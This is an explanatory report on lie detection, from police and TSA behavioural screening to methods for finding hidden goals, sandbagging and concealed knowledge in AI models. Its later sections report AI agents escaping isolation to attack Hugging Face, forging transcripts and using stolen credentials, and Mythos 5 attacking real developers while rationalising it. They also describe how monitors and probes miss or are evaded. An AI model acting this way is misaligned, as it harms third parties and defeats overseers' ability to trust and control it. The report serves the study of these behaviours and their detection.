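The highest court in Massachusetts took up Stevens's point about fear of the police in *Commonwealth v. Warren* (2016). Boston's own data showed that its officers stopped Black men disproportionately often. The court reasoned that a Black man might run to avoid being stopped again, and told judges to consider this before treating flight as a sign of guilt.

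### Too calm and too upset

A stop may last only a few minutes, but suspicion that starts with someone's manner can determine the course of a whole investigation. Smithsonian magazine's *Why You Can't Spot a Liar Just by Looking* describes two innocent men who were imprisoned for murder after police found their behaviour suspicious. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his mother stabbed to death and his father fatally injured at their home on Long Island. Police thought he seemed too calm, and he spent 17 years in prison. Jeffrey Deskovic was 16 when someone strangled a girl from his school. Detectives thought he was too distraught and too eager to help, and he served nearly 16 years.

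Their demeanour helped make Tankleff and Deskovic suspects. Tankleff confessed under interrogation after a detective falsely told him that his father had woken and accused him. Deskovic confessed after hours of questioning that included a polygraph test, and a jury convicted him although DNA recovered from the victim did not match his. A weak sign of guilt can thus lead police to produce evidence that looks much stronger.

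If calmness is more common among the guilty, then a lack of calmness must be more common among the innocent. Calmness and distress could both point to guilt only if innocent people's grief stayed within some middle range, and nobody has shown that it does.

### Points for passengers

TSA, the US airport security agency, tried to make such judgements systematic with a programme called SPOT, short for Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques. It began testing the programme in 2003, and by 2012 about 3,000 behaviour detection officers were working at 176 airports, at a cost of some $200 million a year. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, describes how they worked:

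1. Two officers watched the queue, sometimes exchanging a few words with passengers. They gave points for signs of stress, fear or deception that stood out from the normal behaviour at that checkpoint. TSA thought that an officer could assess an average passenger in under 30 seconds.
2. If a passenger reached a set number of points, the officers searched him and his bags, checked his documents and chatted with him while looking for more signs. This took 13 minutes on average.
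3. If he reached a higher total, or they found something such as a forged passport, they called the police.

TSA trained the officers to recognise 94 signs and kept the checklist secret. According to Smithsonian magazine, it included both averted eyes and a prolonged stare, as well as whistling, complaining and exaggerated yawning.

Officers did not apply the signs consistently. Of the 25 officers GAO's auditors interviewed, 21 said that different officers could interpret some of the signs differently. Over two years, individual officers referred between 0 and 26 passengers per 160 hours of work, and at least 76 of 2,199 officers were not involved in any referral. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than anything else the auditors examined. Passengers differ between airports, so the variation doesn't prove error, but TSA had never tested whether two officers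 watching the same passenger would give the same score.

### "Between 4 and 52 times" better than chance

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes TSA, paid for a study to validate the programme and published it in 2011. Officers at 43 airports screened 23,265 passengers they had chosen by the points system and 71,589 they were supposed to choose at random. DHS reported that the points system was between 4 and 52 times more likely than random selection to identify a high-risk passenger, depending on the measure.

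Passengers counted as high-risk if they had forged documents or a seriously prohibited or illegal item, or if the police arrested them. None of these amounts to planning an attack. A 2008 review for the Department of Defense by JASON, a group of scientific advisers, had already criticised treating the capture of drug smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as evidence of an ability to catch terrorists.

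The comparison was also unfair. Passengers chosen for their behaviour began the second stage with the points that had got them selected, while those chosen at random began with few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so the first group was more likely to meet a police officer and therefore to be arrested. Most arrests in that group were for things like outstanding warrants, public drunkenness or disorderly conduct, whereas every arrest in the random group involved forged documents or a prohibited or illegal item.

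Officers knew how each passenger had been chosen and may have searched the random ones less thoroughly, which would have made the points system look more effective. At one airport the random selection wasn't random, because officers called out whatever number came to mind and picked the passenger at that place in the queue. Some airports left passengers who seemed low-risk out of the random group, which would have made the points system look less effective.

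DHS also studied 41 of the signs in the records of about 248,000 referrals, and found that 14 were more common among high-risk passengers. When GAO analysed the same records, 18 signs were more common among high-risk passengers and 20 were more common among the rest on at least one measure. The records were unreliable and covered only people who had been selected, so they don't establish that half the checklist indicated lower risk. A passenger who reached the threshold partly by yawning needed fewer other signs. If some of those other signs were informative, yawning would be associated with lower risk in these records even if it were unrelated to risk among passengers in general.

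In fiscal years 2011 and 2012, the programme's officers at 49 airports referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and called the police about 8,700 of them. The police arrested 365, or 0.6% of those referred for screening. TSA's list of reasons for arrest had no category for terrorism. Air marshals passed on between 50 and 60 referrals for other agencies to check for links to terrorism, but TSA rarely learned what those agencies found.

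An earlier study of a similar programme in another country suggests that the officers may have been reacting to passengers' physical attributes. Passengers chosen for their behaviour were more likely to face further questioning by security officials than passengers chosen at random, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared them with passengers who had similar physical attributes. The researchers attributed the original result to profiling. At the four American airports that the auditors visited, 5 of the 25 officers said they had seen colleagues profile passengers.

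### The department's reply

GAO recommended limiting the programme's funding until TSA had valid evidence for it. DHS disagreed, arguing that laboratory research has little bearing on airports, that its own supporting studies were unpublished for security reasons, and that the auditors had neglected what passengers say. The first point has some force, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence from airports. Under the procedures, officers were to hold the longer conversation only after selecting a passenger, so what the passenger said in it couldn't justify the selection.

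DHS also said that SPOT aimed to detect fear and stress, not to identify liars or terrorists. But TSA's strategy required behaviour detection to be dedicated to finding people who intend harm. If SPOT detects only stress, using it for that purpose still requires evidence that attackers are more visibly stressed than other passengers, such as those who are late for a flight.

TSA later cut the checklist from 94 signs to 36 and cited 178 sources to support them. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found that 137 were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and the like. Only 20 reported original research, and three of those were both sound and relevant to the signs TSA had cited them for. Those three supported 8 of the 36 signs. In another audit that year, GAO found that TSA could measure how well its explosives dogs and baggage screening worked but had no such data for behaviour detection.

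By early fiscal year 2018, TSA had ended the separate programme and abolished the post of behaviour detection officer. According to GAO, about 2,660 staff moved to ordinary screening. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) reports that screeners trained in behaviour detection still used it, mostly in support of dog teams, and HSToday reported that TSA meant to encourage its use alongside duties such as checking documents. In October 2019 TSA added checks for unlawful profiling to its supervisors' guidance, as GAO had recommended.

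In 2021 TSA still defended the method as a critical layer of security, citing two incidents in 11 years in which behaviour detection had stopped three passengers from boarding with explosive or incendiary devices. Those cases are evidence that some dangerous people attract attention. But as the psychologist Samantha Mann told Smithsonian magazine, nobody can judge the programme's success without knowing how many others went unnoticed.

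### One traveller in a million

Suppose that one traveller in a million is hostile, and that a method catches 80% of hostile travellers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Among a million travellers it will flag, on average, 0.8 hostile people and about 100,000 harmless ones. The chance that a flagged person is hostile is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+99{,}999.9}\approx\frac{1}{125{,}000}$$

If each screening took 13 minutes, officers would spend about 27,000 hours screening flagged travellers for every real case. The assumed rate of one attacker per million travellers is also too high, because about 1.3 billion people passed through the SPOT airports' checkpoints in two years, and that rate would mean 1,300 attackers.

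The assumed method is also far better than any reading of demeanour. To catch 80% of the people sought while flagging 10% of everyone else, a sign needs a *d* of about 2.1. The Concealed Information Test achieved this with skin conductance in mock crimes, whereas the impression of tension has a *d* of 0.27.

TSA's officers were much more selective than this, and flagged about one passenger in 10,000. That avoids most false alarms but lets nearly every attacker through. If attackers looked tenser than other people by 0.27 standard deviations on average, and officers set a threshold that flagged only one harmless passenger in 10,000, they would catch about three attackers in 10,000.

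A defender could argue that searching mostly innocent people does little harm, because a flag leads only to a second search. This is reasonable, since random searches also fall mostly on the innocent, but the method then has to do better than random selection. The table assumes that officers search about a tenth of all passengers and that nervousness follows bell curves of equal width.

| How officers choose passengers | Attackers they search |
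|---|---|
| At random | 10% |
| By the assumed method | 80% |
| The tensest, if attackers are tenser by 0.27 | 16% |
| The most nervous-looking, if attackers resemble the smugglers on the second ferry | 3% |

In that ferry experiment the smugglers looked calmer than the other passengers, so searching nervous people would have caught fewer smugglers than searching people at random. An attacker who knows the checklist can also try to avoid showing its signs, but he can't influence random selection.

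### Lying about what comes next

An officer who asks a traveller about his plans has a statement to test. In *Lying about Flying* (2011), Vrij, Granhag and colleagues asked passengers in an airport departure hall to lie or tell the truth about their coming trip. The lies were as detailed as the truths but less plausible. Detail may be a weaker cue to lies about future trips because even an honest traveller has no memories of the trip to report.

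An honest traveller can remember planning his trip. In *True and False Intentions*, Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues (2013) had some participants plan a mock crime with an innocent cover story and others plan an innocent errand, then interviewed them before they could act. The two groups described their intentions about equally well, but the truth tellers gave more detailed answers than the liars when unexpectedly asked how they had planned the errand. The difference would probably shrink if liars planned their cover stories as carefully as real trips.

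These experiments test whether the stated plan is false, not whether the hidden one is dangerous. An attacker with a real hotel booking and return ticket could answer most questions truthfully. The results may also be unstable, since the replication with ferry passengers failed. The checkpoint studies of facial expression were similarly limited because their participants intended only a staged theft.

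### A border guard on a screen

Between 2016 and 2019 the European Union funded a project called iBorderCtrl, which held trials with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. A traveller sat at a webcam at home while an animated border guard asked about his identity, luggage and trip. Software measured small movements of his face and gave a human guard at the border a risk score to consider.

The developers had tested the lie detector on about 30 people, some of whom lied about what they had packed in a suitcase. It was right about three quarters of the time. Taken at face value, that accuracy gives a likelihood ratio of 3, which would raise a probability of one in a million to three in a million. The accuracy figure could easily be off by 15 percentage points because the test included so few people. When a journalist from The Intercept tried the system at the Hungarian border in 2019 and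 answered honestly, it classed four of her 16 answers as lies.

Outsiders could not examine the project fully. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for its documents and won access to only some of them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected his appeal for more.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which covers software meant to read hostile intent from a face. The Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Police and border authorities may still use emotion recognition and "polygraphs or similar tools" where other law permits. The Act classes both as high-risk, so they must meet requirements on data quality, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

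Those duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include lie detectors and emotion recognition, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

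The Act's preamble cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition, because people show emotion differently across cultures and situations. These differences matter as much at a border as in an office, and a traveller can't easily refuse a guard. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but sets no minimum, so the requirement's effect will depend largely on whether regulators demand tests on new people under realistic conditions.

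### What would justify screening

Real attackers are too rare to test any method on, but an agency can send role players through a checkpoint among ordinary passengers. In *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Ormerod and Dando (2015) did this at international airports. Security agents who looked for suspicious signs caught fewer than 5% of the role players. Agents who asked open questions and then tested the answers, for instance by asking someone who claimed to work in a city how he commuted, caught 66%. The role players had false cover stories but meant no harm, so the result supports questioning as a way to catch people who lie about who they are and where they are going, and offers little support for watching faces.

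An agency that wants to select passengers by demeanour should have to pass a similar test. One group of officers would select passengers by their behaviour, and a computer would select others at random. A second group of officers would search all the selected passengers in the same way, without knowing who had selected them. With 100 role players assigned to behavioural screening, a catch rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight points. False alarms are easier to measure, because almost all real passengers are harmless and a busy airport has thousands of them a day.

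The role players should carry something they are afraid of losing, and some should study the checklist beforehand. The agency should also compare the passengers whom officers flag with others of similar age, sex and ethnicity, since the earlier study's apparent success disappeared in such a comparison. If behavioural selection still finds more role players than a random search of the same number of people, the agency can weigh that gain against what the same officers could achieve by screening bags or working with dogs.

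## Can an AI system's outputs show that it is hiding something?

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, has no face or hands to watch, so the closest thing it has to demeanour is how it writes. Examples include a hesitant tone, a phrase like "I may be wrong" or an odd answer to a simple question. Many current models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act.

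The usual reasons for expecting liars to give themselves away apply poorly to AI models. A lying witness may sweat or raise her voice because fear arouses her body, but a model has no body, and no known mechanism ties its false answers to hesitant wording. Mental effort is a more plausible parallel. A model that has to hide something while doing another task might do that task slightly worse, but only experiments can show whether it does.

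Training can also change a model's manner without changing what it knows. A developer who rewards confident answers will get a confident model, whether or not the answers are true. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that Google's Gemma 3 27B writes as if distressed after several turns of conversation, while two comparable models do not. Anyone who took distress for a sign of lying would fall into the Brokaw hazard, suspecting Gemma more than the others because of a habit.

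### Questioning thousands of copies

An investigator can copy a model and question the copies. A fresh copy has no memory of earlier conversations, so the investigator can ask the same question thousands of times and change only what the model reads beforehand about the consequences of answering. The lawyer in the burglary case can't do this with the witness, so he can't find out what she would have said if he had first promised her immunity.

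Suppose a model answers 80% of chemistry questions correctly under neutral instructions, but only 60% when the instructions add that high scorers will lose access to the internet. With 1,000 questions in each condition, the difference has a margin of error of about four points, so chance doesn't explain it. Whatever its tone, the model can evidently give correct answers that it did not give under the threat. But the longer instructions might have confused it. The investigator should test this by adding a third condition, with an equally long warning about something harmless.

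Like a judgement of tone, this comparison is a black-box test, meaning that it uses only a system's inputs and outputs. But it doesn't depend on any theory of what concealment looks like.

The comparison works only if someone thinks of the right condition. Researchers have built models that answer questions on some topic only if the prompt contains a password. If the password is eight random letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, and an investigator who tried a million a day could need 570 years to find it. Failing to find a rare behaviour also doesn't rule it out. If it never appears in 10,000 trials, its true rate in similar situations is probably below 0.03%, which still allows up to 30,000 cases in 100 million conversations. A capable model might also detect that it is being tested and behave differently at other times.

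### Looking for traces in unrelated answers

Some researchers have looked for signs closer to demeanour. In 2023 Pacchiardi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions just after it had lied or told the truth. A simple statistical formula could predict from its answers whether it had lied.

In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) set a harder test, in which the model has not yet lied about anything. They made three small models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), hide what they knew about a topic such as athletes or wars. They retrained some copies to do this and instructed others in the prompt. They then asked all the models for short stories on unrelated subjects, and trained another small model to distinguish the concealing models' stories from the unmodified models' stories.

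The classifier recognised models retrained to hide a topic more than 95% of the time, even when the model and the topic were new to it. But the retraining had damaged the models' writing and made it more repetitive. The honest models had not been retrained, so the classifier may have detected the damage rather than the concealment. It might be just as likely to flag a model that someone had clumsily retrained for an innocent purpose.

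Models that had only been instructed to conceal were much harder to detect. The classifier reached at most 73% accuracy when it was trained on the same model it was tested on, and it usually failed on new models and topics. Ten computer science students who tried the same task on one of the models were right 64% of the time about instructed copies and 70% of the time about retrained ones. Ashok and colleagues conclude that classifiers are more reliable than people. This is clearly true for retrained models, but for instructed ones the paper reports an overall classifier accuracy of 63%, about the same as the students'.

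Even that modest success disappeared on larger models. The researchers instructed Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to conceal, and trained and tested the classifier on stories from the same model each time. It gave every story the same verdict, which is no better than guessing, and a larger classifier also failed. The stories may still have contained signs of concealment that the classifiers didn't learn. Stronger evidence comes from a single family of models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters, in which instructed concealment became harder to detect as the models grew.

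Ashok and colleagues also tried the 2023 method on their models, and it wrongly classed the ordinary Llama 3 70B as concealing something. This shows that the method can't be used to screen models for secrets they haven't yet lied about. It doesn't refute the original result, which concerned lies the model had just told.

### Models with planted secrets

Investigators do better when they can choose their questions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. They trained each behaviour into some versions with conversations that demonstrated it and into others with documents that described it. They then trained the models not to disclose the behaviour when asked, using two methods, one stronger than the other.

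The investigator was an AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model at length, then listed ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools. In the last three rows of the table, a helper model also wrote many varied prompts for the investigator.

| What the investigator could do | Runs with a correct guess |
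|---|---|
| Hold ordinary conversations | 35.5% |
| Also force the opening words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Also make the model write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| Also make the model continue raw text, outside any conversation | 58.0% |

Without the helper, these techniques were no better than ordinary conversation, partly because the investigator seldom used them. The investigator never tried text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. The best black-box tools also beat every tool that examined a model's internal activity.

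Some behaviours, such as flattery, were plain in ordinary answers. The flattery was itself what the model was hiding, so the investigator did not have to infer it from the model's manner. Other behaviours appeared only through comparison. One model gave nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. When the model had to write the user's messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies and found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

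The success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and protected the secret. Averaged over all the tools, it was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against disclosure. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone auditing a real model doesn't know which group it resembles.

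Every model in the benchmark had a secret, so the results don't show how often the investigator would report a secret in a model that had none. Without that rate, an auditor can't work out a likelihood ratio for a positive finding.

### What a model learns too easily

Kane and colleagues developed a test that doesn't require anyone to guess the situation in which a hidden behaviour appears. It uses finetuning, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. The investigator writes examples of a behaviour she suspects and trains the model on them, but lets only a small random share of the parameters change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in some situations should need only a small change to show it everywhere. Kane and colleagues measure this with the ratio

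$$R = \frac{\text{strength of the behaviour after training a fraction } p}{\text{strength after training all the parameters}}$$

A high *R* at a small *p* suggests that the behaviour was already there.

The researchers first tried the method on five small models that misbehaved only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Each had a twin that always behaved well. The researchers could not distinguish the models from their twins using ten prompting tricks, with 100 answers to each, but finetuning 5% of the parameters let them distinguish all five pairs. They also used the method to distinguish seven AuditBench models from an ordinary model, with examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. They had chosen those seven partly because the behaviour showed clearly in them.

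The test also worked on behaviour that nobody had planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. With 5% of the parameters, *R* was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that earlier searches had never found in the model.

As in the Concealed Information Test, the main difficulty is choosing fair alternatives. Developers generally train models firmly against recommending hard drugs, so Qwen might be slow to learn to recommend them even if it had no particular tendency to make false claims about code. A better control is to train other models on the same behaviour. Kane and colleagues did this with distressed replies, which Gemma learned with a smaller share of its parameters than either of two models without the habit.

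Kane and colleagues do not establish how often the method misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm. The method finds only behaviours that someone already suspects. It isn't purely a test of outputs, because the investigator has to be able to retrain the model.

An AI system's ordinary outputs may contain evidence that a reader cannot see. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained a fresh copy of the original Llama on each secret-keeping AuditBench model's answers to everyday requests. They then asked the AuditBench models and the copies about hidden goals. Under the most direct of three prompts, the AuditBench models disclosed their behaviour in about 22% of answers and the copies in 65%. In a text-only version of the experiment, removing every answer in which a grader could see the behaviour made no significant difference,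 so the copies had evidently learned it from the remaining answers.

The 65% is somewhat inflated because it uses each copy's best result from any stage of its training. But the researchers applied the same rule to copies of a model with no secret, and for 12 of the 14 behaviours those copies falsely confessed at most 1.5% of the time. For the other two, promoting itself and making users emotionally attached, the rate was 16.5%, because the model often invented a goal of this kind when pressed to name a hidden one. The gains were much smaller when the copy came from a different original model, or when the model keeping the secret had received the stronger training against disclosure.

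### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with computer tools, on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

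Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the behaviour of AI agents. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Calling this a motive means that the agents' actions served that result, and implies nothing about feelings.

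Much of the evidence is what the agents wrote. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. In his own summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn about the scorer. Some gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks.

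The stronger evidence is what the agents had already done. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Stolen flags would therefore have been of little use to them, while information about the scorer would have been valuable. This argument doesn't depend on trusting the agents' stated reasons.

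There was too much written evidence for three people to read, so they relied on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had carried out roughly 5% of the activity in the attack. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning. The LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* reproduces an example from the report, in which an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second AI review described the first as possibly too harsh. The investigators saw no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes their admission that they might not have noticed.

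Agents had also tampered with about 7% of the transcripts so that the record showed false results for some commands. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators caught only small, obvious tests of this kind, and they accept that they might have missed a more careful forgery.

If agents joined the attack to learn about the scorer, copies that already had a full description of it should join less often. This comparison would have been the best test of the investigators' conclusion, but they couldn't make it because OpenAI had cut off access to the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI also limited the investigation to a few weeks of activity and seven questions. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, although The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR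 had said such inquiries should establish this.

The conclusion about the scorer is still fairly well supported, because the agents' actions match their words. Greenblatt's statement that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans is less well supported, because it depends on a search for deception by an AI that tended to accept the agents' excuses.

### How far to trust written reasoning

In their reasoning, at least a fifth of the agents wrote that they wanted to tamper with their transcripts, and some openly planned to fake a record for the scorer. They tried to alter the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise the reasoning itself. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, so the agents had never had a reason to disguise it. A year earlier, AI review of GPT-5's reasoning had caught many cases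 of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The review also helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose.

Incriminating reasoning is better evidence than innocent reasoning. Suppose that a model which intends to cheat says so in its reasoning 60% of the time, and that an honest one writes something similar 1% of the time. If the initial probability that a model intends to cheat is 10%, such a passage would raise it to 87%, but the absence of one would lower it only to about 4%. Training can also reduce the 60%, because a model may learn to cheat without mentioning it if its developer penalises reasoning that mentions cheating but still rewards successful cheating. Anthropic has disclosed that, in about 8% of one stage of training, a technical error exposed the reasoning of its model Mythos Preview to the system that assigned rewards. Anthropic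 doesn't know how much this changed the model's reasoning.

Reasoning can also mislead without leaving anything out. In 122 test runs in the summer of 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found 19 actions outside the permitted limits, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure a human into approving it. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model judged that the website was probably "genuinely real". But it then apparently decided that the developers were part of the test.

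AISI later tested this justification with a comparison that can't be run on a human witness. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people despite warnings* reports that the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, and edited it to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked as often as before. It continued to justify this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, and it never mistook a simulated target for a real one. In other trials it agreed that an attack would be harmful and then went ahead.

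AISI calls this motivated reasoning. The steady rate of attack alone doesn't establish this, because a model that sincerely but stubbornly believed the target was a simulation would also have kept attacking. The other results are harder to explain as honest error. Honest mistakes should sometimes go the other way, and a model that attacked only because it thought the harm wasn't real should have stopped once it agreed that it was. AISI saw the same behaviour in other models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though only in cybersecurity tests. It cautions that a model's written reasoning alone can't establish what drove its actions, which would take further experiments and information about its training. Anthropic has acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made the attack look justified.

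## Can signals inside an AI system establish what it knows or intends?

A model's written reasoning is still output, and it can omit things, as a witness's account can. Researchers who have a copy of a model can also record the numbers it computes to produce each word. This is more like attaching sensors to a suspect than watching her face, but someone still has to interpret the readings.

### How a probe works

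A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that someone trains to read a property from these numbers. To build one that detects lies, researchers usually do the following:

1. They collect answers that they already know to be lies or truths, and record the activations at one layer.
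2. They average the activations for the lies, do the same for the truths, and subtract. The result, called a direction, shows which numbers tend to be higher in lies and by how much.
3. For a new answer, they multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add up the results.
4. They call the answer a lie if this score is above a threshold, often one that only 1% of ordinary answers exceed.

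Suppose there were only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) in lies and (1, 2) in truths. Subtracting the truth averages from the lie averages gives the direction (2, −1). A new answer with activations of (2.5, 1) would score 2 × 2.5 − 1 × 1 = 4. The average lie scores 5 and the average truth 0, so this answer looks more like a lie.

A probe's score is a cue like any other, because the probe picks up whatever separates the lies from the truths in its training examples. If all the lies came from long prompts and all the truths from short ones, it might only measure prompt length.

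Small technical choices can also change the results greatly. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the published code set the threshold using the scores of single tokens instead of whole answers. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73%.

### A recognition test for models

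Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts the Concealed Information Test, which looks for signs of recognition. The test starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. The model reads each question with its four options, and Dingeto records the activations at the last token of each option. The recognition direction is then

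$$w = \text{average over questions of } (x_{\text{right}} - \bar{x}_{\text{wrong}})$$

where *x* with the subscript "right" stands for the activations at the right option and the other term is their average over the three wrong ones. On a new question, the option with the highest score along *w* counts as the one the model recognises. Ten questions are enough to find a direction that works well. As in the human test, all the comparisons are within one question, so the topic and the instructions affect every option and largely cancel out.

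Dingeto told eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The test picked out the right answer 70% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% for guessing. These are balanced accuracies, so a preference for one position in the list doesn't inflate them. On questions whose answers the models didn't know, the test picked the right answer 28% to 40% of the time, perhaps because the wording of the options sometimes reveals the answer.

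Dingeto also tested versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B that had learned to hide knowledge or had lost it.

| Version of the model | Right answer recognised |
|---|---|
| Trained to answer wrongly unless it sees a trigger | 85% |
| Trained to answer like a weaker model | 63% |
| Locked with a password, by other researchers | 93% |
| Disrupted by a safety method called circuit-breaking, by other researchers | 90% |
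| Retrained to remove the knowledge | 39% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 85% to 93% for every form of concealment, but that range leaves out the model that imitated a weaker one. The exception matters because a model hiding its abilities might well behave like a weaker model.

The fall to 39% came from unlearning, in which developers retrain a model to remove dangerous knowledge. Before the retraining, the test found the right answer 85% of the time, compared with 35% on questions whose answers the model had never known. In another run, Dingeto tried to remove only knowledge of cybersecurity. Recognition of the right answers fell to 34% in that subject, but it also fell from 91% to 68% in biology and from 76% to 51% in chemistry.

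A low reading doesn't prove the knowledge is permanently gone. Dingeto accepts that light retraining can restore some of what unlearning seems to have removed. The test also can't distinguish knowledge a model has lost from knowledge it never had.

A high reading is better evidence, partly because the recognition direction affects what the model does. When Dingeto added this direction to the activations at a wrong option, Gemma chose that option 19% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The model therefore seems to use the signal when it chooses an answer, though it may not depend on the signal.

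An auditor can make the test much stronger by asking several questions. Suppose she knows the answers to 20 questions on one subject. Assume that the test finds the right option 85% of the time if the model knows the subject and 35% of the time if it doesn't, and that errors on different questions are unrelated. If she treats 12 or more right options as a sign of knowledge, the test will almost always detect a model that knows the subject and will wrongly flag one that doesn't about 2% of the time. A positive result would raise a 10% probability of hidden knowledge to about 85%. A model that concealed its knowledge as well as the one imitating a weaker model would still go undetected about 30% of the time.

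It is harder to decide whether the model is hiding the answer to one particular question. Dingeto compares the option the model seems to recognise with the one it gives, using a copy from before the model learned to conceal. With the model that needed a trigger, a concealed answer scored higher than an unknown one 72% of the time, compared with 65% for a detector that used only outputs. With the midway cut-off used for human cues, the better detector would raise a 10% suspicion to about 18%. On the circuit-broken model, outputs did as well as activations, and combining the two worked best on both models built by other researchers.

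A model can also learn to evade the test. When Dingeto trained one to hide its recognition, the readings fell to the level for unknown questions, while the model kept most of its ability. Dingeto therefore recommends the test only for models not trained to evade it.

### Rift

A model that hides an answer and a model that is mistaken can give the same false answer. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) proposes that their activations differ because only the first model has to handle both the truth and the lie, and calls this difference a conflict signature.

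To measure it, Nyoma arranges the activations at a layer in a table with one row for each token. A standard mathematical method, singular value decomposition, breaks the table into patterns and gives each a strength, from σ₁ for the strongest downwards. Residual rank is the share of the total strength that lies outside the eight strongest patterns:

$$\text{residual rank} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sigma_1 + \sigma_2 + \dots}$$

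Nyoma trained one copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to answer questions wrongly when a trigger word appeared and correctly otherwise. A second copy learned only the wrong answers. Residual rank averaged 0.165 when the first copy lied and 0.077 when the second gave the same wrong answers. In three newer models with no special training, Nyoma compared honest answers with role-played lies about the same facts. The lie had the higher residual rank in all 92 pairs.

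The main difficulty is that the prompts for lies were longer, as Nyoma acknowledges. Longer texts generally score higher, and a table with eight rows or fewer has at most eight patterns, so its residual rank is zero. For one model, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with a repeated filler word until the lengths matched. Lies still scored higher on all 20 facts, but the ratio between the averages fell from 1.49 to 1.33.

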